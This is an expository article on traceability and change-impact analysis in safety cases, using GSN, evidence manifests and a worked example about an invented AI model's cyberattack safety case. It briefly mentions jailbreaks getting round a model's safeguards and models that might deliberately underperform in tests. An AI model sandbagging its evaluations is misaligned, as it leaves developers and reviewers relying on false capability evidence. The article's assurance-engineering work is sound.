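# Traceability and change-impact analysis in safety cases

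## Safety cases and the links between their claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. "Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers arguments of this form for other properties, such as security or availability. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, took them up late. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks.

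Safety cases go out of date. Their authors normally write the first version before the system has seen much use, so they argue from predictions about how the machine and its operators will behave. Kelly and McDermid therefore argue in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that an update is almost inevitable, even if neither the system nor the regulations change. British railway regulations of 1994 required safety cases to be revised "whenever it is appropriate", but rules of this sort offer little advice on how to do it. Revision is hard because the parts of a safety case depend on one another. One wrong test result can undercut a claim, and with it the claim it supports, and an engineer working from a mass of loosely organised prose may not see which other claims are affected. Traceability and change-impact analysis are the two practices that address this problem.

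### Who writes a safety case and who relies on it

In British defence procurement, a contractor often writes and maintains the safety case, but the Ministry of Defence's project team owns it. The Ministry sets out the division of labour in its online guidance system, ASEMS, where *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) makes the project team member with delegated responsibility for safety the custodian of the entire case, whichever contractor maintains it. A safety committee and, if the project has one, an independent auditor review the contractor's account. The duty holder, who answers for the equipment in operation, decides whether to use it, even when the case's conclusion is that the system is not safe enough.

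People who did not help produce the case also rely on it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, counts integrators, certification bodies, regulators and members of the public among the possible stakeholders. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) also lists decisions that a case should inform, including whether to deploy or change a system, whether to collect more evidence and when to retire the system.

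So far, fewer people use safety cases for AI models. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a writer who sends the case to a red team, reviewers whose job is to attack it. The red team either returns the case with objections or passes it to a decision-maker. Buhl and colleagues expect most use, for now, to be inside companies. In one of their examples, someone posts a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) on social media, and the response team opens the safety case that the developer wrote at release to judge whether the existing safeguards are enough. That team may be relying on claims it did not write and tests it did not run. If one of those tests has since turned out to be wrong, the case needs to have been updated so that the team can learn this from it.

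### The argument and the document that reports it

The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the safety case from the Safety Case Report, a distinction that ordinary usage doesn't make. The safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence, which may be held in many different places. The Safety Case Report summarises it at one moment, usually for a milestone such as the start of trials or entry into service. Under the ASEMS procedure, reviewers endorse the report and the responsible official authorises it, but nobody can approve the body of evidence itself. Usage in AI is looser. For example, *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines safety cases as reports.

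The distinction between the argument and the documents that record it matters when something changes. An engineer can correct the argument but leave an old report in circulation with the old number in it, or correct the number in the report without checking which claims relied on it. Kelly and McDermid, whose method follows changes through a diagram of the argument, acknowledge that it helps with the document only to the extent that people understand how the diagram and document correspond. Their remedy is to label each claim in the diagram with the section of the document that states it. SCSC's guidance goes further and calls for explicit references, under configuration control, from claims, assumptions and evidence back to their sources.

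### Claims, evidence, context and assumptions

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. Its users maintain a common definition, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures". In GSN, a claim is called a goal and appears in a rectangle. An evidence item is a test result, analysis or record that an author cites to support a claim. The diagram contains only a reference to it, called a solution, in a circle.

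A solution makes no claim of its own. Its label is a noun phrase, such as "Fault Tree for Hazard H1", and the goal above it must state what the author takes the fault tree to show. This makes the case harder to maintain, because the contents of a test report can change completely while the circle that refers to it stays the same.

Context fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms. If an author claims that an aircraft is safe to operate within defined limits, the document that lists those limits is context. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. GSN also has symbols for strategies and justifications. A strategy describes the reasoning between a claim and the claims beneath it, and a justification gives the author's reason for choosing a claim or strategy.

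Two kinds of link join these elements. *SupportedBy*, a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a claim to the claims, strategies or evidence that support it (Kelly and McDermid use an older name, SolvedBy). *InContextOf*, a line with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The standard forbids loops, so no claim can support itself, directly or indirectly. An element may have several parents, so one test report can support many claims.

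When an author attaches a context or assumption to a claim, it applies to the entire argument beneath that claim, and the author need not draw it again lower down. An engineer who checks only the boxes with a line to an assumption will therefore miss most of what depends on it. A justification applies only where the author attaches it.

The effect of a change also depends on how the links between claims are interpreted. When two claims support a third, the author may mean that the parent claim needs both, in which case it fails if either is lost. Or the author may be offering two argument legs, separate lines of support each meant to suffice alone, in which case losing one leaves the parent with less support but still standing. Under the SCSC standard, the lines to a claim's supporters form one indivisible relationship, so the parent needs both approaches even where the author sets them out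 under two separate strategies. Kelly and McDermid, however, recommend "diverse argument", in which several individually sufficient claims support one parent. The core notation has no symbol to distinguish these arrangements, so an author who intends alternatives has to say so in words.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) records an argument that somebody asserts, but drawing the links does not make them sound. The standard leaves readers to decide whether the evidence supports the argument.

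### What traceability and change-impact analysis deliver

A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a claim and the test report it cites. Traceability is the ability to follow such links in either direction, down from a claim to everything that supports it or up from a test report to every claim that uses it. A GSN diagram records many of these links. It shows which claims meet the safety requirements, which smaller claims and evidence support those claims, and in what context each one holds. Kelly and McDermid observe that safety cases in plain text contain the same relationships but rarely set them out as clearly.

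Traceability records how the parts of a safety case are linked, but it doesn't show whether a claim still holds after a change. Engineers determine that through change-impact analysis, which means working out which parts of the safety case a change affects. The analysis starts from the challenged element, the part that the change touches directly. Every element that an engineer can reach from there along recorded links is potentially affected. The elements that are actually affected are those that no longer hold as stated, and only someone who understands the argument can identify them. Kelly and McDermid call their own rules for following links pessimistic, and they deny that a software tool could do the assessment mechanically.

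Change-impact analysis can raise false alarms by flagging elements that the change does not affect, each of which may take someone a few hours to check. It can also miss affected elements, which leaves claims in force that the evidence no longer supports. Pessimistic rules accept many false alarms to avoid missed impacts, which is reasonable when safety is at stake, but even these rules cannot follow links that nobody recorded.

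GSN does not show links between one item of evidence and another. Engineers often begin with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail and how often. They feed its failure rates into a fault tree, which gives the probability that such failures combine into an accident. If the component rates change, the fault tree is out of date. The 2021 GSN standard does not allow a line from one solution (the element that cites evidence) to another, so a diagram that cites both analyses will not show that one depends on the other. Kelly and McDermid treat this as a limitation of their method and advise engineers to work out such knock-on effects before turning to the diagram, and to keep a separate record of them.

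The gap appears to matter in practice. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) found that the different types of safety evidence seem to evolve together, but no respondent reported using a commercial impact-analysis tool across all of those types.

### A changed system, a changed result, a changed premise

Kelly and McDermid classify changes by whether they affect the requirements, the evidence or the context of the safety case. It also helps those responding to a change to ask whether it is in the system itself, in a result about an unchanged system, or in a premise about the system's surroundings.

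Engineers change a system to correct a fault, improve it, or replace a part that is no longer made. Evidence from the old version may not apply to the new one, so someone has to check each item.

Kelly and McDermid work through an example from a nuclear reactor's control system, where the computer that trips the reactor has to respond in under 5 seconds. Static analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in timing tests was 2.4 seconds. After the regulator's side had accepted the argument, the engineers learned of a flaw in the analysis tool. The discovery didn't change the trip system's response time, but it removed one of the engineers' reasons for believing the system was fast enough.

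Kelly and McDermid illustrate a changed premise with the buzzer that warns British train drivers of danger. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without saying so, that drivers heed the buzzer. If it sounds more often than it needs to, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. The equipment is the same and every test of it remains correct, but the argument now depends on a false assumption. New regulations can also be treated as changed premises, at least for tracing. Kelly and McDermid class them as changes to requirements, but they cross out a piece of context in their diagram of a revision to the British nuclear safety principles.

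The distinction affects what people must do next. When a system changes, they must decide whether the new version may go into use. A changed result also calls into question decisions people have already made using the wrong figure, and the same faulty tool could have produced other results in the same safety case. A changed result is easy to overlook because nothing visible has happened to the system.

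The Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS, illustrates the last point. It gives nine examples of changes that should prompt a revision, including structural modifications, new activities, a different operating environment and use beyond the original design life. Two of the nine concern new information, from accidents and from maintenance, but none concerns an error in an earlier analysis. The Ministry covers such errors elsewhere, with an instruction to question the validity of the whole safety case whenever evidence undermines an accepted argument. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help an engineer find which claims may no longer hold.

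### The example case

The following invented safety case concerns an AI model, M, that a developer wants to offer to customers through an online interface. It is small enough for a reader to check every link by hand.

| Label | Element | Content | Recorded link |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | Claim | Releasing M through an interface adds acceptably little risk of serious cyberattack | Top of the argument |
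| G1 | Claim | M alone completes a test attack in under 30% of attempts | Supports G0 |
| G2 | Claim | Safeguards refuse at least 98% of harmful requests | Supports G0 |
| E1 | Evidence | 0 successes in 10 attempts at the test attack | Supports G1 |
| E3 | Evidence | A trial in which professionals got no further with M than without it | Supports G1 |
| E2 | Evidence | 2 misses in 400 harmful requests | Supports G2 |
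| A1 | Assumption | The test setup draws out M's full ability | Context of G1 |

G0 requires both G1 and G2. The developer supports G1 with E1 and E3, and offers each as sufficient on its own. E1 directly measures what G1 is about. E3 is indirect and relies on the reasoning that if M could often complete an attack unaided, professionals with access to M should have got further than those without it.

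Both legs of the argument depend on A1. If the test setup brought out only part of what M can do, E1 and E3 would both look more reassuring than they should. Kelly and McDermid recommend that the legs of an argument draw on independent forms of evidence, but these two are only partly independent. A1 is also a realistic weakness. Buhl and colleagues list open problems that keep anyone from writing a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, including whether evaluators are drawing out models' capabilities correctly and whether future models might deliberately underperform in tests.

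E2 is the only evidence for G2. Two misses in 400 requests give a refusal rate of 99.5%, which exceeds the required 98% by 1.5 percentage points. This excess of support over what a claim requires is called a safety margin. The step from E2 to G2 also assumes that the 400 requests resemble what attackers would ask, and the case offers no argument for this. Two criticisms by Feakins and colleagues could also be made of the example case. They criticise a published AI safety case on cyberattacks for placing evidence directly beneath a claim in this way, which GSN permits. They also object that AI safety cases rely on tests at the point of release, whereas established practice would also draw on decisions made throughout development.

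E2 also depends on E1, but the table omits this dependency because nobody recorded it as a link in the safety case. The people who prepared E2 wrote its 400 requests from the E1 transcripts, which log what M did in its ten attempts at the test attack.

Then someone finds a bug in the program that scored the ten attempts. It had marked two successful attacks as failures, so the corrected E1 is 2 successes in 10, and the observed success rate rises from zero to 20%. The result has changed, but M has the same capabilities it had on the day of the test. The claim in G1 is still "under 30%".

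## Recording what each claim rests on

An engineer who hears about the scoring bug in the example case can follow a recorded link from E1 up to G1, but the case doesn't record that E2 depends on E1. Unless someone asks the people who prepared E2, the developer will correct E1 and leave E2 unchanged. The best time to record such a dependency is when someone creates it. A year later, the people involved may have changed jobs, and newer files may have replaced the ones they used.

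### Versions and input manifests

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes a way to record these dependencies in arguments drawn in GSN. Wherever a claim or context refers to a development document, such as an architecture specification, the safety case's author adds the document's version number. The author also attaches four annotations to each solution, the circle that cites an evidence item.

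The evidence version number distinguishes a corrected test report from the original, which the circle alone does not.

The input manifest lists everything used to produce the evidence, with versions. For an analysis of a software design, it would include the version of the design that the analysts examined.

The lifecycle phase is the stage of development, such as software architecture design, at which engineers obtained the evidence. It could help an engineer identify evidence that describes a plan rather than the finished product, although Jaradat and colleagues describe no check that uses it.

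The safety standard reference identifies the clause, if any, that requires the evidence. Such clauses are often stricter at higher safety integrity levels, the grades of rigour that a standard assigns according to risk. If a change raises the level of a requirement, engineers should be able to use the reference to find evidence that is no longer good enough. Jaradat and colleagues suggest this use but say they had not worked it out. No standard requires E1 in the example case, so the developer might cite the part of its own safety framework that requires the test.

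### Checks that a program can run

With these annotations, a program can find places where the same argument cites two versions of an evidence item. This can happen when an author updates a figure in one branch but forgets to update it in another.

A program can also find evidence that is out of date. A manifest is a set of pairs, m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}, each giving an input and its version. If any part of the argument refers to input aᵢ at version v, and v > vᵢ, the evidence came from an older version than the one the argument now describes. Engineers who already know that an input has changed can instead search for every manifest that contains an old version of it. The paper acknowledges that build tools such as make have long compared versions in a similar way.

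The paper's example is a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles, where running out of fuel also cuts the power to the steering and brakes. The software has five threads, and a model checker, a tool that explores the states a design can reach, had shown that they could not block one another. Suppose an engineer removes one thread, moves its tasks into another, and updates the version number only in the part of the argument about what those threads do. The manifest for the model checking still lists the old architecture, so the program flags that analysis as suspect. It might also flag a claim about the old architecture, because the claim could refer to the removed thread.

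The checks so far cover only direct inputs. Suppose engineers establish a component's reliability by life testing, enter it in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), and use the FMEA to build a fault tree. The fault tree's manifest lists the FMEA but not the life tests. If the life tests turn out to be wrong, searching the manifests for them will find the FMEA but not the fault tree.

The remedy is to give the failure modes analysis its own manifest. A program can then start with the fault tree's inputs, add the inputs of each, and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is the closure of the fault tree's manifest. If M(e) is the manifest of item e, its closure M\*(e) consists of M(e) together with M\*(a) for every input a in M(e). The fault tree's closure includes the life tests, so an error in the tests can now be traced to the fault tree. Closures therefore supply the links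 between evidence items that GSN does not allow an author to draw.

All of these checks compare only version numbers, so they cannot detect errors. If a scorer has been wrong since its first release, the program flags nothing until someone finds the fault and issues a correction. The checks also flag a new version that only corrects a spelling mistake. The comparison v > vᵢ requires ordered versions, but many AI developers identify files by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents. Hashes have no order, so the test for them is whether the two hashes differ. Jaradat and colleagues had not implemented the checks or tried them on a project, so their paper does not establish that the checks save work.

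Software for safety cases needs somewhere to keep this information. People first used GSN in paper documents, which refer to other documents by name. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue that GSN still gives too little support for tracing an argument to engineering files. They build instead on the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard for storing a case as data. It keeps records of files, including their location and format, alongside the argument, so a tool can open a cited file and check it. Wei and colleagues built a prototype and applied it to an underwater vehicle. A spreadsheet would be enough for a case as small as the one about model M.

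### Manifests for the example case

The developer of M could record E1 and E2 as follows. The names, versions and dates are as fictional as the model.

| Field | E1, version 1 | E2, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 successes in 10 attempts | 2 misses in 400 requests |
| Model checkpoint | M-0412 | M-0412 |
| Safeguards | Off | Filter 2.0 |
| Test harness | Harness 3.1 | Harness 3.1 |
| Scorer | Attack scorer 1.0 | Refusal scorer 1.4 |
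| Prompts | Attack instructions 1.0 | Request set 1.0 |
| Source of prompts | Developer's security team | E1 record, version 1 |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, up to 200 tool calls per attempt | Temperature 1.0, one reply per request |
| Run date | 14 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, the harness is the program that runs the test on the model, and the scorer marks the results. Temperature controls how random the model's output is.

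The missing link appears in the row for the source of the prompts. An engineer who searches for attack scorer 1.0 finds it in E1's manifest and then in the closure of E2's manifest. When the developer corrects the score and issues version 2 of E1, E2's manifest still lists version 1, so the out-of-date check flags E2 as potentially affected, and someone has to look at it.

The manifests also show that E2 used a different scorer, so the bug cannot have affected E2's refusal count. But both tests used harness 3.1, so a fault in the harness could put G1 and G2 in doubt together, although the diagram shows them as separate branches.

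A form that asked only for the name and version of the request set would have hidden the dependency, because E2's form could have been complete without mentioning E1.

### What AI developers record about evaluations

Several recent publications recommend what to record about a test of an AI model, mostly so that other people can repeat the test or compare its results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the scorer, the extractor (the code that picks the answer out of the model's output), the exclusion rules and how uncertainty was calculated. If a language model does the marking, the paper adds that model's version, prompt and settings. Its reason is that a changed parser or harness can change the score of a test that ran correctly. The failure in E1 was similar, since M's ten attempts ran properly and only the marking was wrong.

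The same paper recommends automatically rejecting a run if a required field is missing, the scorer has no version, or a hash does not lead to a file. It also recommends rejecting a manifest that cites a reference that can change, such as "main", the usual name for the current state of a code repository. This last rule is especially useful for a safety case, because a reference to the current version never looks out of date.

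A manifest should describe what ran, which may differ from what someone meant to run. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) distinguishes between the launch command (the intended settings), the checkpoint (how far training got) and the exported model (what the evaluation used). It recommends linking these records, not treating them as interchangeable. Keeping the model's raw output is also worthwhile. *AuditKIT* (2026) presents software that stores outputs once and lets users rescore them, with a separate fingerprint for each scoring configuration. M's developer could then correct E1 without running the test attack again.

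*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for public reports, asks developers to describe briefly how they prompted a model, what tools it had and what resource limits they applied. These descriptions would help a reader judge an assumption such as A1, because a low limit can hide some of a model's capabilities. However, a program cannot compare the descriptions with a version number, so the developer still needs a manifest.

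Existing evaluation records often have large gaps. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gathered results for 22,235 models from 31 reporting formats into a common schema. Averaged across the formats, all the records named the model, but only 23% gave the sampling temperature and 27% the platform that ran it. Such gaps can conceal large differences. LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the evaluation harnesses differed. The collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and papers, so developers' private records may be fuller.

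Even a complete record in this schema would have no natural place for the link from E2 to E1. The schema describes the source of test data as a web address, a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, or "other". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also lists the schema's run date field as optional. Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that the collection could include old and incomplete results, which makes sense for their purpose. A developer who adopts the schema for a safety case should require more of the fields and add a field for evaluations that supplied material to the test.

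### How fine the links should be

An author can link a claim to a whole report, to one table in it or to a single number. If claims link to the whole report, any edit to it triggers an alarm for all of them. More specific links cause fewer false alarms, but authors have to create and maintain more of them.

E2 shows that finer links also carry a risk. Its manifest cites the whole E1 record, which contains both transcripts and scores. The bug changed two scores but did not affect the transcripts. If the developer had versioned the two separately, E2's manifest might have listed only the transcripts, and the correction would not have flagged E2. This would have avoided a false alarm if the people who wrote E2 never looked at the scores. But if they used the scores to decide which transcripts deserved attention, they may have neglected the two attacks that succeeded, and the finer link would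 have caused a missed impact. Splitting a record makes sense when its parts change separately and the people who used it can state exactly which parts they relied on.

Practitioners seem to have more trouble with links that are too coarse than with links that are too detailed. Between November 2013 and January 2014, de la Vara and colleagues ran a web questionnaire for people who had analysed how changes affect safety evidence. They kept 97 valid responses, which covered 16 application domains and 28 countries. Of the 90 people who answered the questions about difficulties, 34 said that links were too coarse in most or all of their projects, and 14 said that links were too detailed in most or all of them. These answers do not show that finer links would have been worth the work of maintaining them. The respondents were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal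 contacts, so they may not be typical of the profession.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Authors can list the files they used, but they may not notice what they took for granted. The survey suggests that software gives little help with assumptions, even recorded ones. Of the 72 respondents who could answer, 68% traced the effects of changed assumptions and operating conditions entirely by hand, the highest figure for any of the 14 types of artefact in the survey. The figure for source code was 32%.

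de la Vara and colleagues cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as an example of badly managed assumptions. Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. On the new rocket, the software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits and failed. The developers had apparently assumed that code which worked on the old rocket was suitable for the new one.

Reviewers can use a manifest to look for such assumptions by asking, for each row, whether the claim would still follow if the entry were different. E1 limited M to 200 tool calls, so a reviewer can ask whether M would have succeeded with 2,000, which bears on A1. In E2, the source row shows that the requests came from M's own conduct in ten attempts at one attack, which is a specific reason to doubt that they resemble what attackers would ask. The author should attach the assumption that they do to G2, where others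 can see and challenge it.

Reviewers can also ask someone else to repeat the test using only what the manifest contains. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the published ones item by item. On one benchmark, the rerun selected different test items from the original, even though both followed the same recipe. The selection depended on the order of rows in the data-processing software, and that order had changed.

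Reruns are a limited way to find hidden inputs. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their records can expose a discrepancy without identifying its cause. A rerun also cannot reveal an assumption that both runs share, such as the belief that the requests in E2 resemble real attacks. The developer could repeat E1 fairly easily, but repeating E3 would mean recruiting professionals for another trial.

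### Who maintains the links, and at what cost

The people who produce an evidence item are best placed to write its manifest. For AI evaluations, the harness can fill in most of the fields, and according to *Inference for Reasoning Models*, such recording has almost no effect on running time. A person still has to record what the harness cannot observe, such as the decision to base the 400 requests on transcripts. Whoever maintains the safety case should be responsible for the links from evidence to claims, because a tester may not know which claims cite a result.

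The cost lies in this human work. De la Vara and colleagues say that a safety case typically contains hundreds of references to other artefacts, and people do not always use the links that a company pays for. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017) reports interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes safety-critical automation systems. The company had put considerable effort into linking its requirements, design, code and tests. Only three of the 14 engineers found the links very useful for impact analysis, and three others found them no help. Most of the rest thought them somewhat useful or had no strong opinion.

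Part of the trouble was access. One engineer described finding a document number in one system, looking it up in another, and then opening a second document and a third to follow the references. Ownership was also unclear. Another engineer said of a large spreadsheet of links, "It is an amoeba, I don't know who is supposed to work with that". An interviewee with a management role said that maintenance costs had risen since the latest revision of the company's safety standard introduced links in both directions. He regarded the increase as a necessary consequence of complying with the standard.

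The engineers relied mainly on experience to decide when an impact analysis was complete. One who had reported that a change affected no documents said, "Either there was nothing to find, or I didn't find it". Missing links create the same uncertainty, because when a manifest has no entry for the source of the prompts, a reader cannot tell whether the prompts had no earlier source or someone left the entry out. Authors can prevent this by writing "none" or "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank.

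The interviews covered a single company, and the main researcher had previously worked at one of its sites. They recorded engineers' opinions of the links but did not measure whether engineers who used the links missed fewer effects of a change. The engineers' lukewarm opinions are therefore weak evidence against keeping links, but good evidence that a company has to make links easy to follow and give each set an owner.

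### How links go stale

A trace link goes stale when the item at one end changes and nobody reconsiders the link. A program can easily detect some signs of this, such as a manifest that lists an older version than the argument does, a hash that no longer leads to a file, or a claim that mentions a removed component. Other signs come from how people work. Several engineers in the interview study kept local copies of documents, which can fall behind the originals, and one used a table of links while doubting that it was complete.

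If M's developer replaced the scores in E1 without changing the version number, E2's manifest would still appear current even though E2 was based on the old scores. In the collection that Batzner and colleagues maintain, nobody can alter a record once it is accepted, and contributors must fix errors by issuing explicit corrections or retractions. The same rule in a safety case would keep version 1 of E1 available alongside version 2, so that an engineer could see which scores E2 used.

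People can also forget why a link is there. One survey respondent complained about unexplained trace links, which made it hard to tell whether a change undermined the justification. A sentence beside each link explaining how the evidence supports the claim would give later engineers something to check.

A safety case that rarely changes may also have stale links. The typical survey respondent reported that changes to requirements, source code and safety analyses each led to an impact analysis in most projects, but that changes affected the safety case in only some. Of 73 respondents, 21 said the safety case was affected in few projects or none. De la Vara and colleagues offer two harmless explanations: the other artefacts had changed before the safety case cited them, or the changes made no difference to the argument. Another possible explanation they give is that companies are failing to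 keep safety cases up to date. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, but a developer can investigate its own case by comparing dates. If the harness, scorer and safeguards have all had new releases since anyone last edited the manifests, some of the links are probably stale.

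## Tracing a change through a structured argument

Engineers can trace a change through an argument by following its recorded links. Kelly and McDermid divide this work into a damage phase, in which engineers find what the change has undermined, and a recovery phase, in which they repair the argument. The damage phase has three steps: recognise the challenge, express it as a challenge to named elements of the diagram, and follow the links from those elements.

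### Recognising a challenge

Kelly and McDermid call requirements, evidence and context the "givens" of a safety argument. All three come from outside the argument, and any of them can change. Aviation authorities added a requirement about inadvertent deployment of thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on landing, after one deployed in mid-air on a Lauda Air flight. Plans to run Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors for longer than intended challenged an assumption about their working life. Operating data may show that a component fails more often than the safety case estimated.

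Changes like these can look harmless to people who don't have the safety case in mind. Kelly and McDermid, who discussed the problem with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, recommend looking for changes routinely and cite two British rules that help to find them. The nuclear safety principles call for a maintenance schedule that includes the tests and inspections on which a safety case relies. Defence Standard 00-55 required contractors to record and investigate every incident that might affect safety.

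Neither rule would necessarily catch the scoring bug in the example case. A programmer might find it and treat it as a routine fix, so the bug report has to reach someone who knows the safety case relies on the scorer.

### Naming the challenged elements

The engineer next puts a cross over each element that the change directly affects. Kelly and McDermid place these crosses only on top-level claims, evidence or context, not on intermediate claims. If operating data contradict the failure rates in a fault tree, the cross goes over the fault tree, even if the engineer is more worried about the claim above it. This helps because several claims may cite the same fault tree, and an engineer who started from one of them could overlook the others.

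In the example case, the cross goes over E1. Searching the manifests at this point shows which other evidence used the faulty item and also needs a cross.

### The rules for following links

Kelly and McDermid's rules depend on what kind of element has changed. A change to a claim, strategy or solution challenges:

- its role in supporting each claim or strategy directly above it
- its role as the parent of each element directly below it
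- its relationship with its own context.

Nothing sits above a top claim or below a solution. The downward rule matters when someone rewords a claim, even though a claim does not support its own evidence. If M's developer tightened G1 from "under 30%" to "under 10%", E1 would not change but might no longer be good enough.

A change to context challenges:

- every claim, strategy or solution to which the author attached that context
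- every element below those, because they inherit it.

The first set of rules then applies to each of these elements. Kelly and McDermid treat assumptions and justifications the same way as context, although under the 2021 GSN standard a changed justification should challenge only the element it is attached to.

In the example case, the first step from E1 leads only to G1, but from A1 it leads to G1, E1 and E3, even though the table records just one link from A1.

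The whole procedure fits into a short algorithm:

1. List the challenged elements.
2. Take an element X from the list.
3. If X is a claim, strategy or solution, flag the elements directly above it, the elements directly below it, and its context.
4. If X is context or an assumption, flag every element to which the author attached it, and everything below those elements.
5. Decide whether the change could affect each flagged element. If it could, add the element to the list, unless it has been there before. If not, write down why and follow that path no further.
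6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty or the necessary repair is clear.

A program can do every step except step 5. Kelly and McDermid built the rules into a tool called the Safety Argument Manager, which shows engineers the possible effects and lets them choose which paths to follow. They found such a tool vital for all but trivially simple arguments. Step 5 is essential because the rules trace effects both up and down the diagram, and every element connects to the top claim. Unless an engineer ruled out some paths, the rules would flag the entire safety case after a single change.

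### A flaw in a timing-analysis tool

In Kelly and McDermid's reactor example, four claims support the 5-second limit on the trip system's response. Two are the results already described, a worst case of 2.7 seconds from static analysis and a slowest response of 2.4 seconds in testing. The third is that the design is simple enough to have a bounded worst-case response time, which tests or code analysis can readily determine. The fourth is that the system will detect excessive or infinite loops.

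Smaller claims support the 2.7-second claim. One, which cites the timing-analysis results, is that engineers used static analysis to find the slowest path through the code. Another is that they determined the input and output delays. The analysis also assumes that the timing figures for each instruction are correct.

The engineer puts a cross over the timing-analysis results because the analysis tool is flawed, then follows the links upwards to the claim about the slowest path, the 2.7-second claim and finally the 5-second claim. Kelly and McDermid describe the lower claims as damaged but the 5-second claim as only potentially damaged. The timing tests did not use the faulty tool, and their slowest result is well below the limit.

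The surviving evidence, however, comes from testing, which finds only the slowest response that the testers happened to trigger, while static analysis aims to find the slowest response that the code allows. If a corrected analysis gave a worst case of 5.2 seconds, the 2.4-second measurement would still be accurate, but the 5-second claim would be false. Kelly and McDermid accept that the argument would be "weaker and more questionable" without the analysis, and then consider how to restore it.

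The rules also lead down from the 5-second claim to its other supporting elements. One of these is the claim that the design is simple enough for code analysis to readily determine the worst case. It should be rechecked because the engineers have just learned that their own analysis was flawed. Kelly and McDermid do not discuss this path. An engineer would probably decide that the design is still as simple as before, and could record that decision and trace the path no further.

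### Tracing the corrected test result

The same procedure applies to the example case, where the corrected E1 is 2 successes in 10 attempts. If nobody recorded the link from E1 to E2, only E1 gets a cross.

| Element | How the engineer reaches it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Challenged directly | Actually affected: "0 successes" is false |
| G1 | Above E1 | Undecided: E1 supports it less strongly |
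| E3 | Below G1 | Unaffected: the trial did not use the faulty scorer |
| A1 | Context of G1 | Probably unaffected: the bug changed the scores, not what M did |
| G0 | Above G1 | Undecided: it needs G1 |
| G2 | Below G0 | Apparently unaffected: it is about the safeguards |
| E2 | Below G2 | Not examined: the engineer stopped at G2 |

The change may affect all seven elements, but it certainly affects only E1. The status of G1 and G0 depends on whether the corrected E1, together with E3, supports "under 30%", and tracing cannot show that.

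A1 would also be in doubt if the developer had tried several test setups and kept the one that scored best, because the faulty scorer might have led the developer to reject a better one.

E2 is the missed impact. The engineer could reasonably stop at G2, because its wording doesn't suggest any connection to a test of M alone. Even an engineer who distrusted that judgement and carried on to E2 would probably find nothing wrong. Checking the link between G2 and E2 means asking whether 2 misses in 400 requests still support a refusal rate of at least 98%, and that arithmetic hasn't changed. The engineer needs to ask whether the people who wrote the 400 requests relied on the wrong scores when they chose their material, and only the entry in E2's manifest would prompt that question.

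With that entry, E2 gets its own cross at the start, and the engineer follows a second path from E2 to G2 and then to G0. Both claims that G0 depends on are now under review.

Flagging every linked element therefore does not catch elements whose links were never recorded. An engineer can examine every path in the diagram, write down a reason for closing each one, and still miss E2.

### Why the rules raise false alarms

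A link shows that two elements are related but not which changes matter to the relationship, so a trivial correction to a test report challenges the same claims as a change to the test result. The core notation also does not show whether a claim needs all of its supporting claims and evidence, so the rules have to allow for that possibility.

In *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) cite research suggesting that engineers spend an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on change-impact analysis. They aim to reduce the unnecessary part of this work.

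Their algorithm starts with a change to a model of the system, such as a diagram of its components. It uses recorded links between the model and the safety case to mark every element of the case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". "Revise" means the element refers to something that has changed, so its content may need rewriting. "Recheck" means the element may no longer hold, and "reuse" means the change does not affect it. The algorithm goes one step from each element marked "revise", in every direction allowed by rules adapted from Kelly and McDermid's. It spreads "recheck" marks only upwards, from evidence and smaller claims to the claims they support. This prevents one change from flagging the whole safety case.

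Kokaly and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a car's powered sliding door, which must not open or close while the car is moving faster than 15 km/h. One control unit checks the car's speed before it operates the door, and a redundant switch independently cuts the power above that speed. When the designers remove the switch, the algorithm marks eight elements "revise" and four "recheck".

### Six ways to make the analysis more precise

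The first technique links individual terms in a claim, rather than the whole claim, to parts of the system. One claim in the door example is that a control unit sends accurate speed information to the redundant switch. If only the switch changes, the engineer can revise the reference to it and keep the rest of the claim. This requires claims with clearly identifiable terms, which may not be feasible in ordinary prose.

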